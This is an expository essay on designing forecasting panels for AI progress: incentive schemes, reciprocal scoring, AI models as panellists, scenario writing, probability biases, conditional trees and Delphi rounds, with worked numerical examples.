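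Giving the whole prize to the best forecaster is worse, because it pays people to exaggerate. Suppose ten panellists all believe that an event has a 20% chance, and the closest forecast wins a prize, split equally if there is a tie. If all ten say 20%, each can expect a tenth of the prize. Anyone who says 19% instead wins all of it if the event doesn't happen, which has an 80% chance. The others can do the same, each going slightly lower, until everyone says 0%. One person then does better by switching to 100%, which has a 20% chance of winning the whole prize. The contest can settle with eight people saying 0% and two saying 100%. Each then expects a tenth of the prize (0.8/8 or 0.2/2), and nobody gains by switching. A reader would see a confident majority and a committed minority, even though all ten panellists believe the chance is 20%.

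Contests with many questions weaken this effect but don't remove it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* acknowledges that large prizes for top performers can encourage more extreme forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) adds that forecasters have the same incentive without large cash prizes if they can publicise a top placing, and suggests keeping the winners anonymous. It also proposes paying a group in proportion to the Brier score of its joint forecast, which gives members a reason to share what they know.

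More sophisticated contest rules can also fail. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) gives the example of a contest between one well-informed forecaster and three weaker ones. The rules reward honesty as long as each forecaster treats everyone's beliefs as fixed, but they can reward misreporting once forecasters work out what the others are likely to report. For most panels, small payments that rise linearly with each member's own score are safer.

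### Reciprocal scoring

None of these payments works for a question that resolves in 2100, or for one about what would have happened under a different policy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed paying forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts instead. The organiser divides people with good track records into two groups that can't communicate, then pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the true one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends the method for questions about existential risk, and LEAP's organisers list it as an option for future surveys.

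Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their payment scheme has bad equilibria. In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by changing their own answer. The problem goes away if everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer and knows that at least one of the three always does the research.

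Minority views face a more serious difficulty. In the formal model, forecasters care partly about the truth and partly about the prize, so each reports a weighted average of their own best estimate and the answer they expect from others. These two numbers are the same in the model because forecasters have no prior reason to favour any answer, so each expects the others' answers to match their own estimate on average. A forecaster who knows she is in the minority expects the others to answer differently. If she believes 50%, expects the others to say 2% and cares equally about truth and money, she will report 26%. If she cares only about the money, she will report 2%.

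Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters may ignore evidence they expect the other team to miss, such as an article in a language few people read. They propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it (0.9⁵⁰). But the payment depends on the other team's median, so whoever finds the article would have to mention it and persuade about half the team. The hidden-profile experiments suggest that the finder would often not even mention it. A large team also doesn't help someone whose argument everyone has already heard and rejected.

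Reciprocal scoring has done fairly well in tests of its accuracy. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Some competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, others competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. Median errors, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, were −0.53 for outcome-based scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group, where lower is better. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than outcome-based scoring on a second measure covering each person's whole range of estimates. But that measure favours narrow ranges, so it can't show whether reciprocal scoring harmed forecasts of extreme outcomes.

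*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants have more reason to be truthful when they know they are predicting superforecasters than when they are predicting people like themselves. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary forecasters will work hard to match a trusted panel. This is somewhat different from reciprocal scoring between equal groups, in which each group predicts the other's forecasts.

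In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths under 13 possible policies. For the first four days they worked alone, without message boards or anyone else's figures. The two teams' policy rankings were closely correlated (0.83), but the scheme rewarded agreement, so the correlation is weak evidence that the rankings were right. The median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000. The actual number was just under 379,000, near the forecasters' 75th percentile.

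Of the 19 people who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, by about 15% on average. Karger and colleagues consider it an advantage that reciprocal scoring can avoid forecasts that fall into two clusters. This is a drawback for a panel that wants to keep minority scenarios in view, because a real split between camps should produce two clusters. Such a panel could still use reciprocal scoring as a second question. Members would first give their own forecast in private, then earn money for predicting the other group's median.

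### When a forecast of the panel passes for a forecast of the world

The published results must also keep members' own beliefs separate from their predictions about colleagues, which LEAP's first report did not do. The institute's announcement and paper reported a 23% chance of rapid progress, but that figure was the average expert's prediction of the share of panellists who, at the end of 2030, would choose the rapid scenario over a slow and a moderate one.

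The probability of a scenario and the share of panellists expected to choose it are different quantities. Suppose that 80% of panellists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and that 10% will choose it even if progress is slower. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should then predict a share of 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%. Someone who gives it a 60% chance should predict 52%. Their beliefs differ by 50 points but their answers differ by only 35, so both ends of the panel look more moderate than they are. Readers can't work out the panel's beliefs from the published average, because each panellist made their own assumptions about how the others would vote.

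Readers caught the mistake within days of the paper's release in November 2025. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) first criticised the scenarios, then quoted the question's exact wording alongside the paper's description of the answers. After further exchanges, the institute corrected both the announcement and the paper to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The correction can't fix the data, because some panellists probably misread the question too. One superforecaster on the panel said publicly that he had misread it.

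The Forecasting Research Institute worded its question so that anyone could score the forecasts by counting votes, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. It could have asked both how likely each scenario is and what share of the panel will choose it, which would have given it the panellists' probabilities as well as forecasts that can be scored. In its survey of April and May 2026, the institute asked panellists for their timelines to the rapid scenario.

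### AI models as panel members

AI models can fill a panel in minutes, and they have become respectable forecasters. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that two bots narrowly outscored one of the professional human forecasters. Teams of professionals still beat teams of bots in every comparison that *AI Forecasting in 2026* covers, but the gap is closing. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a Metaculus estimate that building forecasting software around a model improves its forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the model itself.

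For a panel meant to provide different views, the models' accuracy matters less than whether they reason differently from each other. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran a whole Delphi survey with AI models. Five copies of a model played different experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, while another model summarised their answers between rounds. The panels predicted AI agents' performance on three cybersecurity benchmarks well, with an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points for the two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. On another set of questions, a GPT-5.1 panel came within 5 points of one human panel on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points.

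The expert roles added little variety, so five roles on one model are closer to one panellist than to five. On questions about ransomware, forecasts from different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while forecasts from the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. After the panellists read the summary, the gap between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In a separate test, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the varied experts with five identical superforecasters, and the panel's average moved by only 2 or 3 points.

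Adding more panellists won't help much if their errors are strongly correlated. If panellists are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then *n* of them are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, five are equivalent to 1.19 and fifty to 1.24. In the Metaculus tournament, the top two bots combined beat the best bot alone, but adding more bots, up to about ten, brought no further improvement, and adding more after that made the team worse. The bots added last were presumably weaker than those already in the team, and may have made many of the same mistakes.

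Models from different companies give more variety, but the spread between them is still a poor substitute for the range of human opinion. Lorenz and Fritz also used two models to repeat a survey of ice-sheet experts about sea-level rise. Under strong warming, both models' median estimates for 2050 were about half the human experts', so an organiser who compared only the models would have seen agreement. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Long-range questions about AI probably resemble the ice-sheet forecasts more than the benchmark tests. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and the differences between models, because the final spread within a panel is too narrow.

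Organisers can avoid most of these problems by keeping the AI forecasts out of the human average. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this for questions about American politics, listing the forecasts and reasons of three AI systems beside those of an expert survey and Metaculus. Readers can see where the AI systems differ from the people, and a dozen similar bots can't outweigh two human dissenters in the average.

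AI panels may be most useful before the human panel begins, as a cheap way to find badly worded questions. Lorenz and Fritz noticed that their AI panels' estimates were far too low on one question about ransom payments. The models' written reasoning showed that four of the five panellists in each panel had multiplied the share of victims who pay (30%) by the average payment ($550,000), both given in the briefing, when the question asked only about the size of a payment. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. A similar trial run might have caught the confusion in LEAP's question before any human panellist answered it.

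## Writing the scenarios and giving them probabilities

A panel can only give a probability to a future that somebody has described. In the imaginary panel of ten, the two dissenters have so far said only that AI will take over all AI research before 2029. If they write this out as a scenario, with causes, a sequence of events and consequences, the other eight can examine it. But people tend to overestimate how likely a future is once they have imagined it in detail.

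### How Shell wrote its scenarios

Scenario planning developed after the Second World War at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the US Air Force founded. Nobody had experience of war between two nuclear powers, so the physicist Herman Kahn wrote imaginary histories to provide what he called "ersatz experience". *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes how businesses later adopted the method. The method's most famous user was the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where Pierre Wack ran the work from 1971 to 1981. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) explains how his team did it.

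Shell's planners began by looking for the most important uncertainties. In France they chose whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would loosen its control of the oil market. Two possible answers to each gave them four scenarios. Planners still widely use this two-by-two grid, but Wack found that combining obvious uncertainties taught managers little. Four scenarios for the whole company in 1971 had the same problem, as Shell's managers found them reasonable but had no idea what to do with them.

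The planners then separated what was uncertain from what was already settled. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows the rain has fallen can predict trouble at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares, far downstream, about a week later.

The planners tested whether a story was consistent by asking what everyone in it would want. The oil companies' reasoning implied that Saudi Arabia would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985. The Saudi government would then have earned more than it could usefully spend, and inflation would have reduced the value of whatever it saved, so it would have done better to leave the oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would start to shrink after about five years, which gave Iran a reason to raise prices. Endless growth in cheap oil suited the customers, but it required the producing countries to act against their own interests.

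In September 1972 Shell's planners presented six scenarios. Three had a supply crisis around 1975, and three assumed there would be enough oil. They called one of the optimistic ones "three miracles". The first miracle was finding the necessary reserves in every oil province at once, when Shell's exploration staff saw a 30% chance of finding them in any one province. If the finds were independent, the chance would be 2.7% for three provinces (0.3³) and 0.24% for five. The other miracles were that producers would willingly drain their reserves, and that no war, accident or surge in demand would ever require spare capacity.

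The planners also watched for early signs of which scenario was coming true. One optimistic scenario needed ten years of slow growth, and they dropped it when the industrial economies boomed in 1972 and early 1973. By then the supply crisis had become their baseline. They kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too soon. The crisis came in October 1973, about two years earlier than the 1972 scenarios had assumed.

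In *Scenario Planning*, a guide for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, Paul Schoemaker likewise builds stories from basic trends and uncertainties. Two of Wack's practical lessons also apply to forecasting panels. A set of scenarios should include the future most people already expect, because people tend to reject a set in which everything looks unfamiliar. The set should also be small, with a memorable name for each scenario. Wack later thought six unnamed scenarios had been clumsy.

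Shell is a single case, and the account of it comes from the man who ran the project. Even he says that no more than a third of the company's key decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months after he presented them.

### Whether a scenario should have a probability

Many scenario planners refuse to attach probabilities. Shell's kind of planning "has never really been about predicting the future", according to Harvard Business Review (2013). Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often right. They assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail at the turning points, when people need them most. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Unprecedented events also have no past frequency from which to calculate the odds. And if planners give one scenario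 a 60% probability, managers may plan for that one and ignore the rest.

Forecasters argue that a set of scenarios without probabilities can be too broad to use. RAND published four scenarios for China's position in 2050, ranging from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". Scoblic and Tetlock object that a government facing every possibility from rise to collapse may be unable to act, because it needs to know which future is most likely.

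Planners judge how likely scenarios are even when they don't assign numbers. Wack considered the crisis scenarios the most likely and ruled out the three miracles, and Shell made decisions on that basis. Numbers would have let other people check those judgements. The worry about the 60% label justifies publishing all the scenarios together, but it is a weak reason to leave out the numbers.

The forecasters also object that a good story makes a future seem more likely than it is. This objection is harder to answer, and the effect applies to any panel that writes scenarios before asking for probabilities.

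### How stories inflate probabilities

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried scenario exercises on political experts and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had already sorted the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. The foxes generally forecast better.

One exercise asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 100%, as they should. The experts then considered more detailed branches, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. These outcomes were also mutually exclusive, but their probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes, as Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

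According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, more detail made the inflation worse. It was also worse for experts than for well-informed outsiders, and worse for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), adds that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most susceptible. This is awkward for an organiser, because an AI panel tries to recruit open-minded specialists to imagine great change.

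Two errors of judgement help explain the result. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events on its own. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of someone who thinks a war with China triggered by a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause. The clash makes the war easier to picture by supplying a reason for it, but a war with China from any cause includes a war triggered that way. Each extra event in a story can only lower its probability. A story with six steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has a 26% chance of coming true (0.8⁶).

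Under the unpacking effect, people give an event a higher total probability when they consider the ways it could happen one by one. A forecaster might put the chance that AI takes over AI research before 2029 at 10%, then give 6% to its happening through bigger versions of present systems, 5% through a new method and 4% through a secret government project. Her total is now 15%, although she has learned nothing new. It rose because she focused on each route in turn and didn't consider the many ways the event could fail to happen.

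The evidence that scenario exercises raise forecasters' probabilities is stronger than the evidence that they harm accuracy. Caplan stresses that the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. But there were only two exercises, and a higher probability was not obviously a mistake for Canada, which came close to a crisis in 1995 when Quebec's voters rejected independence by about one percentage point. LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited.

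Asking the experts to correct their totals did not undo the damage. Hedgehogs tended to go back to their original forecasts. Foxes moved towards the proportions they had given the detailed scenarios, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

Writing a story about an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Schoemaker found that people who had to give reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes narrowed their ranges because they didn't believe their own reasons. A minority scenario can therefore seem less plausible if the majority writes it. The two members who believe in it should draft the text, and the other eight can then criticize it.

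### A randomised test of scenario training

Scenario thinking did better in a much larger experiment. The Good Judgment Project was Tetlock and his colleagues' entry in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the project's first two years. In the first year, the project randomly assigned forecasters to about 45 minutes of scenario training, 45 minutes of probability training, or no training. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see how others' forecasts were distributed, or to work in teams of up to 25.

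Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and to use decision trees. Probability training taught them to look for base rates, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in the first and last weeks of a question. The project adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so scores run from 0 to 2 and a 50% forecast scores 0.5.

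| Training | Alone | Alone, seeing others' forecasts | In a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44, then 0.31 | 0.42, then 0.30 | 0.42, then 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41, then 0.29 | 0.39, then 0.28 | 0.36, then 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40, then 0.29 | 0.36, then 0.23 | 0.35, then 0.19 |

Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so these averages partly reflect their choices. After adjusting for this, Mellers and colleagues found that scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat scenario training. Working in a team also helped. But scenario training made almost no difference to the raw scores in the middle weeks of a question, and in the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams.

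This result is compatible with what happened to the foxes, because the training included warnings against the errors that had misled them: overpredicting change, writing incoherent scenarios and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Collins notes in *Better forecasting* that forecasters also learned to examine their assumptions and consider best and worst cases. No group wrote scenarios without the warnings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the scenarios from the effect of the warnings. Its questions also stayed open for an average of only 102 days, a much shorter period than a forecast for 2050 covers.

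The project dropped scenario training after the first year and kept probability training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over four years of tournaments. An AI panel could easily make time for this training.

Good training doesn't always improve forecasts of unlikely events. In September 2011 the project asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, though one surprising outcome is little evidence against the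 training. Steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%, respectively, would have earned those scores.

### Scenarios written for AI

Some published AI scenarios are much easier to forecast than others. The Forecasting Research Institute uses three short descriptions of the world in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the moderate one, it runs semi-autonomous laboratories, completes coding tasks that take a person five days, and controls robots that do basic household jobs. In the rapid one, it outperforms all software engineers, runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and controls robots that do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people.

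In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), 69 economists estimated the probability that each scenario would "most closely" match 2030. On average, they gave the moderate scenario 47% and the rapid one 14%, which leaves 39% for the slow one. They gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 61%, compared with 62% from AI experts and 55% from superforecasters.

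The words "most closely" make the three scenarios exclusive and leave no future out, since one description is always the nearest. But two panellists may classify the same world differently, for example if AI writes superb software but robots still can't fold laundry. The scenarios also group very different futures together. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion by 2028 has to choose "rapid", as does someone who expects only competent AI managers by 2030. An extreme minority scenario can therefore be hidden within a broad category, even when the category's probability is published in full.

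*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI automates AI research during 2027. The authors have explained that 2027 was their single most likely year at the time, but that their median dates were later. Suppose a forecaster gives this automation a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the other 48% spread over later years and "never". Her most likely year is 2027 but her median is 2029, and she gives it only a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The full story, which also includes espionage and a choice of endings, is far less likely than that.

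In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in general terms that they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. Many different futures would fit this view. Asking a panel which of the two texts is more likely would favour the essay simply because it makes fewer specific predictions.

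A fairer approach is to take one important event from each text, such as AI doing nearly all AI research by 2030 and most large employers reorganising their work around AI by the same date. Combining these two events gives a two-by-two grid like Shell's. In one of the four boxes, AI research is automated but hospitals and law firms have barely changed. A panel that treated the two texts as the only options might never consider that outcome.

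### Repairing probabilities that add up to 130%

Suppose a panel member considers four mutually exclusive scenarios for 2030: slow progress, moderate progress, rapid progress under tight government limits, and rapid progress without them. She estimates each probability separately and gives 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%, which add up to 130%.

The quick repair is to divide each number by 1.3. The slower method is to work down a tree, answering one question at a time:

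1. Will progress be slow? She says 50%.
2. If it isn't slow, will it be moderate or rapid? She says 60% moderate and 40% rapid, so moderate progress gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% and rapid progress gets 20%.
3. If it is rapid, will governments impose tight limits? She says 60%, which divides the 20% into 12% and 8%.

| Scenario | First rating | Rescaled | From the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 31% | 50% |
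| Moderate | 35% | 27% | 30% |
| Rapid, with limits | 30% | 23% | 12% |
| Rapid, without limits | 25% | 19% | 8% |
| Total | 130% | 100% | 100% |

Rescaling takes the same proportion from every scenario, so it works only if she inflated them all equally. But rapid progress appeared twice on her list, and the unpacking effect may have raised its total. Rescaling leaves it at 42%, but it came to 20% in the tree, where she considered rapid progress as a whole. This could be why Tetlock's foxes did not recover their accuracy when they corrected their totals.

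Another arithmetical fix is to subtract the same amount from each rating, here 7.5 points. Unlike rescaling, this is certain to improve her Brier score, summed over the four scenarios, whichever one happens. But it can eliminate minority scenarios. If the ratings were 60%, 40%, 27% and 3%, subtraction would take the 3% scenario below zero, whereas rescaling would leave it at 2.3%.

Trees introduce their own biases. An unsure forecaster may split the probability close to evenly at every fork. In the tree above, even splits would give slow progress 50% and each kind of rapid progress 12.5%. If the first fork had been whether progress would be rapid, even splits would have given rapid progress 50%.

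Long trees can also make an unlikely scenario look nearly impossible. Suppose a scenario requires six developments and a forecaster gives each a 70% chance. Multiplying these gives the scenario a 12% chance. But if one breakthrough would bring about most of the others, the later developments might each be 95% likely once the first has happened, which raises the scenario's chance to 54%. Members need to assume at every fork that everything above it has already happened. They should also ask whether other routes lead to the same outcome, since a tree that follows only one route leaves out the chance of the others.

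An organiser can guard against these problems by asking members for the probability of each broad outcome before anyone reads the detailed scenarios, then having them work through two trees that start with different questions. If a member's probability of rapid progress is 20% from one tree and 42% from the other, the member hasn't settled on a view, and averaging the two numbers would hide that.

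### Forecasts that depend on a scenario

With a set of exclusive scenarios, a panel can also forecast what would follow from each. LEAP did this in its ninth survey, in May and June 2026. It asked about AI-related catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers:

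| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Panel members who think rapid progress is unlikely can still answer the question about it. The whole panel then considers the minority scenario, and nobody has to pretend to believe in it.

A panel can calculate an overall forecast by multiplying each conditional forecast by the probability of its scenario and adding the results. For example, the economists gave slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. If we assume a 4% risk by 2100 in the moderate scenario, the overall risk is 0.39 × 2% + 0.47 × 4% + 0.14 × 10% = 4.1%. The rapid scenario has a probability of only 14% but accounts for about a third of the risk. If the panel dropped it and rescaled the other two probabilities to add up to 100%, the overall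 risk would fall to 3.1%. These totals are rough because the 4% is invented and the other numbers come from two different panels.

The fivefold difference by 2100 does not mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths, because rapid progress might come with an arms race or weak regulation that causes some of the extra danger. Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. If progress is slow, nobody can score the forecasts that assumed rapid progress.

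### Question clusters and conditional trees

A panel would have to wait decades to score a scenario set in 2050, so Scoblic and Tetlock suggest attaching a cluster of short-range questions to it. For the "Triumphant China" scenario, they proposed asking whether China would control the disputed island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. Each question has to pass the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant.

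The forecasts can give a warning before anything happens. If skilled forecasters raise the chance of China taking the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy learns something useful. A varied cluster of questions makes people less likely to read too much into one event. Scoblic and Tetlock also recommend questions that could count against the scenario, because people who have imagined a future tend to notice evidence that it is coming true.

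RAND and Metaculus have turned this idea into a procedure, which Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman set out in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. A team breaks each scenario down into the forces driving it, then into observable signals, and then into questions with clear resolution rules. It ranks the questions by how much the answers would reveal, gives them to forecasters, and revises the scenarios as the forecasts change.

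LEAP's ninth survey contains a possible question for such a cluster. The median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The answer will be known years before 2030, but it will be weak evidence because the gap between the two forecasts is small and reported losses had already doubled between 2022 and 2025.

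A conditional tree shows how much an early answer should matter. It starts with a question that resolves soon and asks for the probability of the scenario after each possible answer. Suppose the imaginary panel asks whether an AI system will complete a month-long research project unaided by the end of 2027. All ten members agree that the chance of "yes" is 90% if AI is going to take over AI research before 2029, and 30% if it isn't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the takeover after a "yes":

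P(takeover | yes) = P(takeover) × 0.9 / P(yes)

| | Takeover before 2029 | "Yes" to the early question | Takeover after "yes" | Takeover after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight members | 2% | 31% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| Two members | 50% | 60% | 75% | 12.5% |

The two sides now disagree about something that will resolve in 2027, and each knows in advance how much the answer should change its forecast. The most valuable questions are those whose answers would change people's forecasts a lot, which forecasters call cruxes. One "yes" would raise the majority's probability from 2% to only 5.8%, but four independent "yes" answers of the same strength would raise it to 62%. Four benchmarks that usually rise together would provide little more evidence than one.

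The tree also exposes inconsistent forecasts. A member's overall probability has to equal the average of her two conditional probabilities, weighted by the chance she gives each answer. If she says 2% overall, but 10% after a "yes" and 1% after a "no", and gives "yes" a 31% chance, her answers imply 3.8%. She may have overestimated the "yes" branch because it was vivid, or her 2% may have been too low.

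The weak point is the link between the early question and the scenario. Nobody has seen AI take over AI research, so the panel's 90% and 30% are guesses, and members may disagree about them as much as about the scenario. The questions are also hard to forecast at longer ranges. Scoblic and Tetlock acknowledge that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away.

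Some scenarios may also give little warning. If AI research speeds up suddenly after one discovery, every question could resolve "no" until shortly before the takeover, and a panel that followed its tree would have lowered the scenario's probability each time. Before any question resolves, the two dissenters should therefore write down which signs they expect, by what date, and how much a missing sign should lower the probability.

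## Running the discussion: anonymous rounds and organised dissent

Once the imaginary panel has private forecasts and written scenarios, its members still have to learn from one another. The two dissenters may know something the other eight don't, or the eight may have spotted a flaw in the dissenters' reasoning. Organisers want members to change their minds because of arguments, not because of rank, confidence or numbers. They can keep members apart and pass anonymous answers between them, or let them argue and make sure someone opposes the majority.

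### How a Delphi survey works

Members of a Delphi survey never meet. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classic procedure, which researchers at the RAND Corporation devised in the 1950s and which Lorenz and Fritz automated with AI models:

1. Members say in their own words which issues matter, and the organiser turns their replies into questions.
2. Each member answers privately, for example with a year or a probability.
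3. The organiser sends everyone the median and the quartiles, between which the middle half of the answers lie.
4. Members answer again. Those outside the quartiles may also have to explain why, and the organiser passes on their reasons without names.
5. The organiser repeats the third and fourth steps until the answers settle, then takes their average as the group's forecast.

Most organisers now write the questions themselves and skip the first step. This saves time, but members lose their best chance to raise a scenario the organiser hadn't thought of.

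Sending only the median and quartiles can also hide a minority. In the panel of ten, the median and both quartiles are all 2%, so the eight would see a summary that looks unanimous. The organiser can avoid this by sending everyone the full list of answers.

The stopping rule matters just as much. Some organisers stop when the answers agree, for instance when the middle half fall within a narrow range. That rule would end this panel's survey after one round, before anyone had read the dissenters' reasons. In a more evenly split panel, it would keep the survey going until enough people gave in. Rowe and Wright recommend stopping when the answers no longer change, however far apart they are. They say it would be a mistake to hold more rounds to try to force a consensus if members have good grounds for different forecasts. They suggest three rounds are usually enough. In one experiment accuracy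 improved until the fourth round, and in another it improved until the third and then fell.

To judge whether forecasts have stabilised, an organiser needs to compare each member's answers from round to round, because the median can stay the same while members change their minds. If the two dissenters drop from 50% to 5%, the median stays at 2%, although a fifth of the panel has changed its forecast. The organiser also needs to compare small probabilities as ratios. A move from 2% to 0.5% is only 1.5 percentage points, but it cuts the forecast by three-quarters.

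People also tend to drop out after each round. If the dissenters leave, the remaining answers will appear to have converged, so comparisons between rounds should include only people who answered in both. Asking only the outliers for reasons may make this worse, because they can avoid the extra work by leaving or by moving towards the middle. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking everyone for reasons, since people with similar forecasts may have reached them in different ways.

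### Whether Delphi improves accuracy or only agreement

Answers generally move closer together over the rounds of a Delphi survey, but it is harder to show that they become more accurate. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports a large set of experiments at RAND in which students estimated facts they were unlikely to know, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. They saw their group's median and quartiles, then answered again. The median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80.

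Dalkey's explanation resembles the one that Becker and his colleagues later gave for their online networks. Students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. When the others moved towards the centre, they pulled the group's average towards the answers that had stayed the same.

But students mostly moved because they were far from the median, and only slightly because they were far from the truth. An outlier who happened to be right would therefore also tend to move toward the median. The spread of answers shrank by more than the errors did, and Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too much. This made a narrow spread in the second round a weaker sign of accuracy than an equally narrow spread in the first.

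Rowe and Wright's review of later studies is more favourable to Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of estimates from people who had not interacted in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. The advantage over the plain average is weaker than it looks, because only five of the 12 studies reported significant improvements and the other seven gave partial support. Many of the participants were students answering almanac questions.

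Parenté and colleagues found in 1984 that Delphi rounds improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. A panel that forecasts the year AGI will arrive, assuming it does, may therefore gain more from Delphi than one that forecasts whether AI will ever take over AI research.

Delphi may also get credit for improvements that come simply from thinking again. In an experiment that Rowe and Wright describe in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), people forecast economic and political events over several rounds. Between rounds, some saw averages, some saw other people's reasons without the averages, and some got no feedback. Accuracy rose in all three conditions.

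Accuracy rose most among people who saw others' reasons. They changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth, unlike changes by people who saw only averages. Dalkey had found no benefit from reasons, but in his test only the outliers wrote them, and the participants were students guessing at almanac facts, who may have had little to explain.

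Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, asked whether the rounds make forecasts better or only more alike. They studied people forecasting Australian rules football and found some support for the idea that less confident members are more likely to change their answers. Such changes improve accuracy only if confidence reflects knowledge. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that confidence may instead signal status, and that some pressure towards consensus remains even in an anonymous survey.

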